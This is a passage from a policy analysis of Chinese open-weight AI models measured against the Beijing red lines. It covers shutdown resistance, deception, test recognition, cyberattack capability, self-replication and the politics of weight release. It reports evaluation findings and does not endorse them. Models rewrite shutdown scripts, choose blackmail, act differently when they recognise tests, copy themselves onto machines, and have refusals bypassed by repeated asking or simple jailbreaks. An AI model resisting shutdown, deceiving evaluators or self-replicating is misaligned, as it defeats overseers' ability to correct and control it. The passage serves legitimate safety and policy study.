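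None of the five Beijing red lines mentions resisting shutdown. The closest is the one on power seeking, but rewriting one script counts as an undue increase in power only on a broad reading. The behaviour better fits the Shanghai Consensus, which warned about systems that undermine their creators' control.

### Deception, and models that recognise a test

A model crosses the Beijing red line on deception only if it can consistently mislead its designers or regulators. Occasional dishonesty does not cross it, but developers can easily cause such dishonesty by accident. Liu and colleagues found that when only 1% to 5% of the training examples were flawed, models became dishonest in unrelated areas too. This matters for open-weight models because many people train their own versions, often on data nobody has checked carefully.

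*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot's model in two set-ups. In one, Moonshot hosted the model with its filter on, and the model reasoned before answering. In the other, an outside company hosted the published weights without the filter and with reasoning switched off. Each scenario was run for 100 episodes in each set-up.

| Measure | Hosted by Moonshot | Published weights, outside host |
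|---|---|---|
| Chose blackmail in a scenario that invited it | 4% | 22% to 26%, depending on the method of scoring |
| Score on a test of honesty under pressure (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tried to persuade users on topics classed as undermining control | 7% | 95% |

The differences are large, but Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning at the same time, so these results don't show how much each contributed. K3 also had no tools and answered only once, so the audit measured what the model wrote, not what it would do as an agent.

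Agarwal's most troublesome finding for evaluators is that K3 usually recognised the test. In 100 episodes that he read himself, K3 wrote every time that it was being evaluated, and in 42 it quoted the name of the scenario family. A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual, which would make it look safer than it is. It could also misbehave because it treats the scenario as fiction. K3's results don't show which is more common. With the published weights, it recognised the blackmail scenario as a test in 91% of episodes and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of them. In a scenario about murder, it recognised the test in 98% of episodes and never took the harmful option.

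DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Agarwal included for comparison, chose blackmail in 98% of episodes and almost never said it was in a test. His audit appeared on 10 August, three days before DeepSeek released the version Concordia tested, so his result is for an older version.

### Cyberattacks and weapons

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3. They published preliminary findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They measured cyber capability in two ways.

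In the first test, the model had to turn 41 known weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier. But K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

The second test was an attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two best completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. (The evaluators had switched off the safeguards around the American models so as to measure their full ability.)

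The network test measures autonomy in a narrow sense. K3 planned and carried out a long series of actions without help, but people had chosen the goal and given it access to the network. The evaluators didn't test whether K3 would copy itself, resist shutdown or deceive them. A good result in this evaluation would not have ruled out loss-of-control risks, and K3's hacking ability doesn't show that it would try to escape.

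UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems when directed to and given initial access. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks requires serious harm, and a small company could easily consider its losses from such an attack serious. K3's one success in ten attempts on a simulated network is therefore uncomfortably close to the line, and on some readings over it. However, the network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path to the end.

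The gap between open and closed models is also shrinking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If it stays at four to seven months, an open model should match the American models in the K3 comparison by February 2027 at the latest.

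Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials in Beijing didn't regard them as an unacceptable risk. He also argues that a model's score measures only part of a threat, since Anthropic needed skilled people and enormous computing power, as well as its new model Mythos, to find so many weaknesses. This argument is weaker when a model can complete an attack alone, as K3 did once.

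There is much less direct evidence about weapons. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Agarwal found that K3 answered 88.9% of questions correctly on a standard test of hazardous biological knowledge, compared with 85.0% for GPT-4o.

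Neither result shows that a model has crossed the red line on weapons, which depends on whether the model *substantially* increases what somebody can do. To measure that, researchers would have to compare how people perform on realistic tasks with and without the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such studies are missing in some areas and that benchmark scores are an imperfect substitute.

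### The evidence for each red line

| Red line | Most relevant result for Chinese open models | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Qwen3.6-27B broke into three machines in turn and copied itself onto each | Crossed on a strict reading, against easy targets; survival outside the laboratory untested |
| Autonomous improvement | Agents changed their memory and standing instructions | Mostly untested; no measurement of an open model building an equal or better one |
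| Power seeking | Needless copies; attempts to rewrite a shutdown script | Related behaviour in artificial situations |
| Assisting weapon development | High scores on biological knowledge; few refusals | No direct measurement of how much the models help |
| Cyberattacks | Kimi K3 completed one of ten attacks on a simulated network | At or near the line for weakly defended targets |
| Deception | K3's recognition of tests; its low honesty score with the published weights | Warning signs, but no proof of consistent deception |

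The relevance of these results to a real loss of control depends on how it would begin. In the Palisade test, people supplied two of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues list. They supplied the tendency, by telling the model to spread, and the setting. Someone who wanted to release a self-copying system could do the same with downloaded weights. The test is mostly realistic for that case, except that the targets were weak and the model knew where to look.

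Success on replication tests is much weaker evidence that a model would start copying itself unprompted. Air and colleagues point out that UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests, even though success on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The shutdown tests come closer to measuring a tendency, because nobody told the models to resist. But the researchers designed situations that gave the models a reason to resist, and nobody knows how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

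The Chinese experts who told Webster to expect the first extraordinary dangers in American systems were roughly right about capabilities, since the leading American models were clearly better at both hacking and copying. But harmful tendencies don't follow the same order. In Agarwal's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose blackmail, while DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly always did. A model's behavior depends heavily on how its developer trained it, so a Chinese developer can't count on an American company to discover its model's harmful tendencies first.

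## Whether the lines can be held after weights are public

To enforce a red line against a running AI system, somebody has to notice that the system has crossed it, find the machines it runs on, and stop or repair it. A company that hosts its own model can do all of this, but once the weights are public, neither the company nor a government can do it reliably.

### What nobody can undo

UK AISI says that releasing a model's weights permanently removes provider-side safeguards and the power to withdraw the model. Cheung and Wang add that once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither developers nor regulators can see where they went. DeepSeek's filters cut one model's attempts to rewrite its shutdown script from 40% of runs to 12%, but those filters run on DeepSeek's servers and aren't released with the weights. A model's own refusals are part of the released weights, but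 they can be weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

A published model can also become more dangerous even if its developer does nothing. Other people write better agent software for it or train it further, so a test on release day shows only the minimum it can do. CNAS worries that some judgements will be wrong because nobody can measure dangerous capabilities reliably, and an open model that passes a badly set threshold spreads worldwide.

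Even careful testers will eventually miss something. Suppose they judge each release correctly 98% of the time, and Chinese companies publish 20 strong models:

chance of at least one mistake = 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

A developer that hosts its model can correct such a mistake the next day, but once the weights are public, the mistake stays in every copy whose owner doesn't replace it.

This is a strong argument against relying on enforcement after release. Some mistakes may still do limited harm, since a flaw may be minor, and a hacking model becomes much less useful once defenders have repaired the weaknesses it can find. People in China who favour open release have several replies, most of them about how likely or how serious a mistake would be.

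### The cost of running a large model

One reply, from the Zhipu engineer, is that few people have enough computers to run the largest models at a threatening scale. Webster adds that an attacker also needs the skill to find and exploit weaknesses.

An attacker can rent the hardware needed to run Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, presumably in compressed form. One of Nvidia's B300 chips has 288 gigabytes and cost $7.19 an hour to rent in late November, or about $170 a day. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, calls the hardware hurdle brutal, which is true for anyone who wants to buy the chips.

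In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI measured the cost of a serious attack. They report that GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack six recent versions of Firefox by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. This took about $1,000 of computing, enough to rent one B300 for six days. The model worked autonomously, so on this task it supplied much of the skill as well.

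The reply works much better for autonomous replication than for weapons advice. Every new copy needs its own suitable hardware, so a self-copying system would have to keep finding or paying for expensive machines. Someone who wants advice on a weapon needs only one copy for a few hours.

The cost of reaching a given level of ability is also falling. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. A model that is too expensive for most attackers at release will become affordable, and nobody can withdraw it when it does.

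### Closed models fail too

Tse and colleagues point out that customers have overridden the protections on closed models too. If thieves stole a closed model's weights, the developer would have no more control over the copies than if it had published them.

How often the safeguards fail still matters. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, published the study, so an independent comparison would be useful.

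The larger difference between closed and open-weight models is what the developer can do after a failure. Anthropic was able to switch off Mythos and Fable worldwide in June, but Z.ai couldn't do the same with GLM-5.3. Still, keeping weights private isn't enough, since a model could also escape from its developer's own servers.

### How far behind the open models are

The Chinese experts who told Webster to expect new dangers in American systems first are relying on a delay before those dangers appear in Chinese systems. Beijing would have to use that delay either to block the next open release or to copy the American remedy and let the release go ahead.

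How much time this allows depends on the gap, and estimates differ a lot. Epoch AI uses an index of general ability to compare Chinese models with American ones and, in a separate analysis, open models with closed ones. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Epoch AI's newest estimate for hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the public release of the first closed model with a given general score to the first public release of weights for an equally good model.

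| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average; between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| Open and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
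| Kimi K3 at the release of its weights, general ability | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at the release of its weights, general ability | 64 days | Raschka |

Some of the difference comes from the date of measurement. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by Raschka's count, because 29 days had passed since Moonshot published the weights. For a warning, the shorter figure is the relevant one, since officials can act only until the release. The October estimate for hacking has the same problem. It rests on GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index. GPT-5.5 had passed that score in April, and Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, so the gap at release was between four and five months. (Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.)

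So the common estimate of six months is too long for recent general-purpose releases, and somewhat too long for hacking. Raschka notes that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Those earlier results would lengthen the warning only if the companies told somebody about them.

None of these numbers measures loss of control. UK AISI says its results for hacking don't carry over to other capabilities, and nobody has published a similar gap for replication or for evading shutdown.

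### When a warning comes early enough

Suppose an American company releases a model with a new and dangerous ability on day 0. Outside testers need 60 days to discover and demonstrate it. Chinese officials then need 45 days to understand the result, decide, and tell the companies to hold back similar models, so the order arrives on day 105.

The time to spare is

spare time = lag at release + wait for the next release − discovery time − reaction time

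The wait depends on the release cycle. A company that publishes a flagship every six months might reach the dangerous level just after one release and hold the model until the next. But China has several leading developers. If four of them each publish every six months, at evenly spaced times, a new flagship comes out about every six weeks and the average wait is three weeks. A cautious official would assume no wait, as the table does. The last column shows what happens if officials need 180 days, roughly the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April and the Commerce Ministry's draft export list in October.

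| Lag at release | Spare time if officials need 45 days | Spare time if officials need 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 270 days (nine months) | 165 days | 30 days |
| 180 days (the common estimate) | 75 days | 60 days too late |
| 95 days (Kimi K3) | 10 days too late | 145 days too late |
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 41 days too late | 176 days too late |

With a six-month lag, the argument works if officials telephone the companies instead of writing a new rule. At K3's lag, the result depends on luck, because the order would arrive ten days after the weights were public if there were no wait, but eleven days before with an average wait of three weeks. At K3.1 Pro's lag, the weights would usually be public before the order arrived.

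The time it takes to discover a danger matters as much as the lag. Anthropic described the danger of Mythos when it announced the model, so outsiders did not have to discover it. In such a case, even a 64-day lag leaves officials 19 days. Companies can often see a dangerous skill in their own test results before launch. A tendency to deceive or to resist shutdown may take much longer to find, especially in a model that can tell when it is being tested, and it may not appear in the American model at all.

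Smaller models make the officials' task harder even if they react in time. Officials might persuade the four or five companies with trillion-parameter models to wait, but a few months later another company could reach the same ability with a smaller model that the order didn't cover. GLM-5.4, for example, has well under the two trillion parameters in the draft export list, although its rank on public tests could still bring it under the controls.

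The argument fails completely when the danger appears only after users modify the weights. Suppose the American model looks safe on day 0 because customers can reach it only through the developer's servers. A Chinese company publishes an equally capable model on day 64. On day 150, somebody retrains that model to evade its operators, so the warning comes 86 days after the release. A longer lag wouldn't help, because nobody outside the American company could have run the same experiment on its model. For the warning to come before the release, either the American company would have to retrain its own model for harmful purposes and report the results, or the Chinese developer would have to do so before publishing.

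### What happened after Mythos

The summer of 2026 tested the timing argument. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to trusted defenders. Shen (2026) reported on 8 July that the policy researcher Mark Witzke thought China might judge such models too dangerous to release, especially openly.

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. According to Cornelißen, the company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and its safeguards needed more work. By the company's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor. Two weeks later the weights were public. In September, American government evaluators called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

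As the experts expected, the danger appeared first in an American model. Beijing had more than four months' notice, which gave officials an opportunity to act, but the notice led only to a two-week delay and no known intervention by the state. Officials may have judged the risk acceptable, since GLM-5.3 was still somewhat weaker than Mythos on Epoch AI's index (160 against 165). They may also have trusted Z.ai's safeguards, or been too slow.

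The evidence is better for the milder version of the argument, in which Chinese developers copy remedies instead of stopping releases. For example, China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the upgraded model's hacking skills.

Before GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had also used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. UK AISI thinks of the gap mainly as time to prepare before an ability becomes available without safeguards. Preparing doesn't require anyone in Beijing to block anything. But the Firefox experiment shows the limits of this approach, because publishing a repair can also show an attacker where the weakness was.

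### Rented chips and late models

The American government may now be lengthening the lag, though not to make open models safer. Chinese companies have been renting American chips in other countries instead of importing them. BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, announced a new rule against this, saying it wanted to prevent companies from using remote access to get around existing chip restrictions.

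The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. The government is accepting comments until 19 January, so the limit could change.

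*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At typical efficiency, that many chips would perform roughly 10²⁵ operations in a year, so they would need about ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the computing threshold in China's draft export list. A company could still rent smaller amounts in several unconnected places, but these would be much less useful for training one large model.

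The same rule formally removes the abandoned January 2025 framework's export category for model weights. The United States is therefore tightening control over the computers that train Chinese models, but not over the weights.

American companies have also made distillation harder. Since September, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly given suspicious customers worse answers or sent their requests to weaker models. Two releases now look likely to be late, according to people familiar with the companies' plans.

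| Model | Earlier expectation | Current expectation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 (about 3 trillion parameters) | November 2026 | End of 2026, or the first quarter of 2027 or later under the new chip rule |
| Kimi K4 | About six months after K3 | Mid-2027, if Moonshot loses all its computing abroad |

Cornelißen cites an estimate by DeepSeek researchers that the lag, now three to six months, could grow to nine if American companies stopped distillation entirely. Nine months would restore most of the warning time in the table. But Chinese companies are already adapting. Moonshot is looking for computing capacity in Europe and, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), has switched to distilling models whose owners have not blocked it. Z.ai has a strong release in GLM-5.4 while its larger model is late.

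Longer gaps between one company's releases add little warning time as long as its rivals keep publishing. If Moonshot released a flagship once a year and three other companies kept releasing one every six months, the four would together publish seven a year instead of eight. Delays also don't make models that are already public any safer. They could even make a known flaw last longer, because the usual remedy for a faulty open model is a better successor, and users would wait longer for one.

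### Controls that survive release

Most controls that don't depend on recalling anything apply before the weights are public. The main one is testing, which is useful only if the developer is still willing to change its mind. Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted service 11 days before it published the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI used that time to test the model's hacking skills. But Moonshot's hosting arrangements allowed them to run only some of their tests, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Eleven days was also too short to cover the 60-day discovery period in the timing example.

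A longer staged release would help more. If a company offered its model only as a hosted service for three months, outside testers would gain 90 days, and K3.1 Pro's result in the timing table would change from 41 days too late to 49 days to spare. The company would lose some of the publicity and outside computing power that make open release attractive, but it would still release the weights eventually. Testers would also need private access to the weights during those months to test what a modified version could do. These tests would also show whether a safety margin like DeepSeek's accounts for later modification.

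Limits on large-scale hosting can still work after release, because a company that serves a trillion-parameter model to thousands of customers needs a data centre that a government can find. Regulators could require such hosts to filter requests, install corrected versions and stop serving a model found to be dangerous. There is a precedent for regulating hosts by scale, since the American chip rule already treats data centres differently according to how much computing they provide to certain customers. Such limits would cover much of the ordinary use of the largest models and make it harder for a self-copying system to rent machines in bulk, but they would not stop an attacker who rents one chip for six days.

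Evidence that nobody has yet collected could settle some of the disagreement. Before each release, testers could record the most dangerous behaviour they can produce, including by retraining the model, and compare it a year later with what outsiders have achieved. If outsiders rarely did much better over 20 or 30 releases, testing before release could be the main safeguard. If they repeatedly did much better, that would support those who want the strongest weights kept private.

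For the fast-follower argument, researchers would need to know where dangerous tendencies first appear, as they now do for hacking skills. They would also need at least one case, with dates, in which a warning sign in an American model led a Chinese company or ministry to stop an open release. For loss of control, someone would have to test whether a modified open model can keep finding hardware and avoid removal on networks with ordinary defences.

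## Who influences release decisions

Chinese companies can publish model weights without the approval of the scientists who signed the red lines. The state could intervene, and CNAS reports that the options in the Commerce Ministry's summer talks with developers went as far as barring public release. But no official is known to have blocked a release. To change what is released, the scientists would have to persuade a company's managers or an official willing to overrule them.

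Observers have offered four explanations for why the warnings and the releases both continue. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about what companies and officials will do.

### Different people with different powers

On this view, the warnings about loss of control and the open-weight releases need little reconciling, because they mostly come from different people. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or MiniMax is among the Chinese signatories of the first four dialogues. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* finds a similar divide inside the state, where the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, and those with power often have little experience of such talks or interest in them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that the bodies with authority over AI lack the specialised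 capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

The signatories are still much closer to power than most academics. The table draws mainly on *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

| Signatory | Route to the state | Tie to model developers |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Outside adviser to the State Council; chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms | None found |
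| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | None found |
| Andrew Yao | Xi praised his scientific work in a public letter | Many people at leading AI start-ups took his undergraduate programme |
| Zeng Yi | Sits on a national AI governance committee; directs a Beijing institute that appears to test models | None found |
| Wei Kai | Works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the industry ministry | CAICT's industry alliance organised the companies' 2024 safety commitments |
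| Huang Tiejun | Chairs the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | BAAI develops its own models |
| Lu Chaochao | Works at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory | The laboratory develops its own models |
| Zhang Peng and Tang Jie | Their company took part in the Commerce Ministry's talks | Chief executive and co-founder of Z.ai |

Whether a company's leaders have signed red-line statements is a poor guide to what the company does. If the division of roles explains the releases, a company run by signatories should behave differently from the others. Z.ai is run by signatories and differs slightly, having delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. Tang Jie is also listed on the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* page. But DeepSeek, which has no known signatory, has the strictest public rule of any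 Chinese developer.

The signatories might not stop releases even if they had the power. In February 2025, Fu Ying publicly disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, who had warned of catastrophic risks from publishing ever stronger models. Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

The division helps explain why visitors to the same conference came home with opposite impressions. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin writes that most Chinese laboratories treat safety as a compliance matter and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Several people told him that if Washington really cared about safety, it would sell them more chips, because laboratories short of computing power test less thoroughly. Paul Triolo, by contrast, thinks China's safety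 community "should now be taken seriously". Graylin bases his judgement on conversations with developers and people close to the regulators, while Triolo writes mostly about researchers who evaluate models.

### Institutions that build models and write the rules

Two institutions don't fit this division. One is Shanghai AI Laboratory, which publishes the InternLM family of open-weight models. It also runs OpenCompass, a large platform for testing models, and co-wrote a risk framework for developers. Triolo sees an advantage in this combination because people who have trained large models know how later training changes a model's abilities and how test questions leak into training data, which outside testers find hard to learn.

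He also sees limits to the laboratory's role, since it is a state-supported institute that develops models, operates commercially and might also judge its competitors. He has found little public evidence that it can legally require a company to hand over a model before release, or that its findings affect regulators' approval decisions.

IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes BAAI as a government-backed institute that develops cutting-edge AI. BAAI also evaluates models and helped draft the voluntary standard for websites that host open models. Its chairman, Huang, signed the Beijing red lines and the Global Call.

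An institution in this position has a reason to write rules that let it keep publishing, but it also knows which rules a developer can follow. Outsiders can't easily tell whether self-interest or practical knowledge shaped a lenient rule. This matters more in China than it would elsewhere because few independent evaluators there could check.

### A danger that officials expect later

Officials may share the scientists' concern and still approve of today's releases if they think the serious danger is yet to come. Webster makes the best case for this, drawing partly on the views of Chinese experts who expect new dangers to appear first in American systems.

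Plenty of official language supports it. MIRI quotes China's UN ambassador telling the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition in AI to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that everyone ignores. According to Singer and colleagues, the Politburo spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" at a study session that April. On 8 July 2026 Xi told the country's scientists that AI's double-edged nature was increasingly apparent. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes his tone as shifting from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

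If this explanation is right, officials should pay more attention now that Chinese models have caught up. In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu recalls that decision makers treated foundation model safety as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged. Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful" shift now that the models are close to the best.

Officials who expect a danger within a few model generations also have good reason to start testing for it, but there is less evidence of such preparation. In early December, no binding rule required developers to check whether a model can copy itself or resist shutdown. Officials may trust laboratories to do this voluntarily, or they may overestimate how much time they have. Singer and colleagues point out that a new danger could arise first in a Chinese laboratory, in which case there would be no American warning.

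Webster cites Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks a serious incident could lead Beijing to stop open releases of the most advanced models while still allowing others. Webster adds that a disaster traced to a Chinese model could bring recriminations like those over Covid. But he also cautions that people who keep asking when Beijing will close its models may be repeating the mistake of American scholars who spent years asking why China had not democratised as it grew richer.

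### Concern as diplomacy

Sceptics suspect that talk of human control is useful abroad and has no downside at home. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says China wants to set global rules for AI. To do that, it needs to sound responsible. Lu makes a similar point about credibility, though she leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. Open source serves the same purpose. In *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, Zheng (2026) describes Beijing using it to argue for its vision of global governance. Warnings about AI and offers of free models can then be part of the same pitch.

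If the sceptics are right, China's safety institutions would mainly address foreign audiences and have little power over Chinese companies. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the clearest example. Its backers launched it alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leaders include Yao, Xue and Zeng, and Fu has been its most prominent spokesperson.

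China's AI safety institute is a network of organizations. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* lists eight members, including BAAI, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua and Peking University. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after the 2025 World AI Conference, reports that the institute had no budget, no dedicated staff and no website in Chinese. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. The Chinese institute does no testing of its own, although some members do.

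Even its name depends on the audience. In English "safety" comes before "development", and in Chinese the order is reversed.

Sheehan was told that the push for the association began in 2024, when the American government was preparing the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. By this account, foreign contacts told the Chinese that they couldn't be considered for an invitation without an institute. Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed the government to create one, and parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of it. The association is not formally part of the government, but Sheehan and others heard that it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates AI policy across ministries.

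This history supports the sceptics about the state's motive. Singer and colleagues agree that the government probably backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* suggests that the state was less calculating, and that the loose network reflects a lack of unified leadership in Chinese safety research and a government that had not made up its mind.

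Singer and colleagues think the scientists are genuinely worried, and some have said so within China in stronger terms than diplomacy would require. In 2024 Yao told a conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Sincere scientists can still serve a government's purposes while using its support for their own.

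Companies' promises have also appeared to constrain them little. AI Frontiers found that, as of 2025, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was not part of the second round of domestic commitments. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy is the main evidence against the sceptics because it could prevent the company from releasing a model, though it is not known to have done so.

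Graylin agrees with the sceptics about Beijing's motives but not about the consequences. An agreement in which China gives up little may still be worth having if it lets each side check on the other in a new way.

### Gains that outweigh the danger for now

The remaining possibility is that officials and companies see the danger but judge that the benefits of openness outweigh it, at least this year. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium calls the popularity of Chinese open models a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. Graylin reports that companies earn little from text-based AI services in China and get a growing share of their revenue from abroad.

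This predicts that companies will keep releasing models while the gains are large, and that a company will close a model when closing it is more profitable, however safe the model is. Alibaba fits this prediction, having closed its largest models and then reopened them. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that the closed phase was a business decision and that the government had not pressured them to close weights.

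That last claim is odd, because Reuters had just reported the ministry's talks with developers. Graylin offers three possible explanations: the laboratories didn't yet know, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restrictions were narrower than a general move to closed models. The October export draft supports the third explanation, since it restricts open releases less than it restricts some private transfers.

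Of the four explanations, this one best accounts for what companies have released. It is also the hardest to disprove, because almost any release can be attributed to some kind of gain. A better test would be whether companies keep releasing models when the gains fall, and the United States may provide that test. Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) mentions a reported push by the Trump administration to shut Chinese open-weight models out of the American market. If that market closed and Chinese companies kept publishing their best models, something other than foreign revenue would have to explain it.

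The state may already have influence over DeepSeek's release decisions. Graylin says the company is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model, and counts on the state to secure its future. A state shareholder could press DeepSeek to release more models or fewer, but it isn't publicly known whether it has done either.

### Ideas that can be traced

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi, and that intellectuals help inspire and frame it. A warning followed by a policy on the same subject would not be enough to show that the red lines influenced policy. Shared wording, a named source or a person who worked on both documents would be better evidence.

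The best-documented case of influence is the phrase that AI must always remain under human control, which Sheehan traces to the ethical norms of 2021. Xue Lan chaired the committee that published those norms, and Xi adopted the phrase in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Xue, who later became a signatory, therefore helped shape Xi's language, but the joint statements did not, because the initiative came out before the Oxford group had published anything. The phrase also contains no instruction about weights.

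The association's founding document is a closer match to a joint statement. In March 2024 the Beijing signatories wanted governments to be able to "stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Eleven months later the association wanted the international community to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version of the association's document is even closer, because it uses *fenfa* (分发), "distribution", where the English has "proliferation". The document, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, also addresses red lines and early-warning thresholds. Yao and Xue were involved in both, so the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence.

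However, the association's six proposals leave out the Beijing statement's call for governments to make developers register their strongest models. The association couldn't have enforced such a requirement anyway.

The most important evidence that the scientists' statements influence release decisions concerns DeepSeek. The company's policy takes its red-line categories from the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and it covers the subjects of the first Beijing red line. Lu Chaochao of the laboratory signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and Concordia's chief executive signed the Shanghai one. DeepSeek's use of the framework is documented. The evidence that the statements influenced the framework is good but circumstantial, since it rests on shared people and subjects.

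Other apparent cases of influence show only that one event followed another. Six months after the Beijing statement listed self-replication and power-seeking by AI, the standards committee TC260 warned of both. Researchers everywhere were discussing these dangers by then, and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, so the committee's drafters could have found the ideas in many places. The companies' commitments of December 2024 closely follow those that developers made in Seoul. Wei Kai of CAICT, whose alliance organised the December commitments, did not sign a statement by the scientists until July 2025.

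### What caused the tightening of 2026

In April 2026 the scientists called for delays to some open releases. The Commerce Ministry began talking to developers about limits on foreign access in June and published its draft export list in October. This sequence suggests that the scientists influenced the ministry, but several other events in the same months may also explain its actions.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Evidence that it contributed |
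|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos | April | Two of Reuters' sources described deep official worry about it |
| Scientists sign the London statement | April | Timing and a shared subject |
| Beijing orders Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus | April | The same fear of losing technology came up in the ministry's talks |
| Washington orders Anthropic to block foreigners from Mythos and Fable | June | It coincided with the talks, and officials feared that America would use Mythos against China |
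| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July | Too late to have started the talks |
| American and Chinese officials discuss AI in New York | September | Too late for the talks; no known link to release rules |

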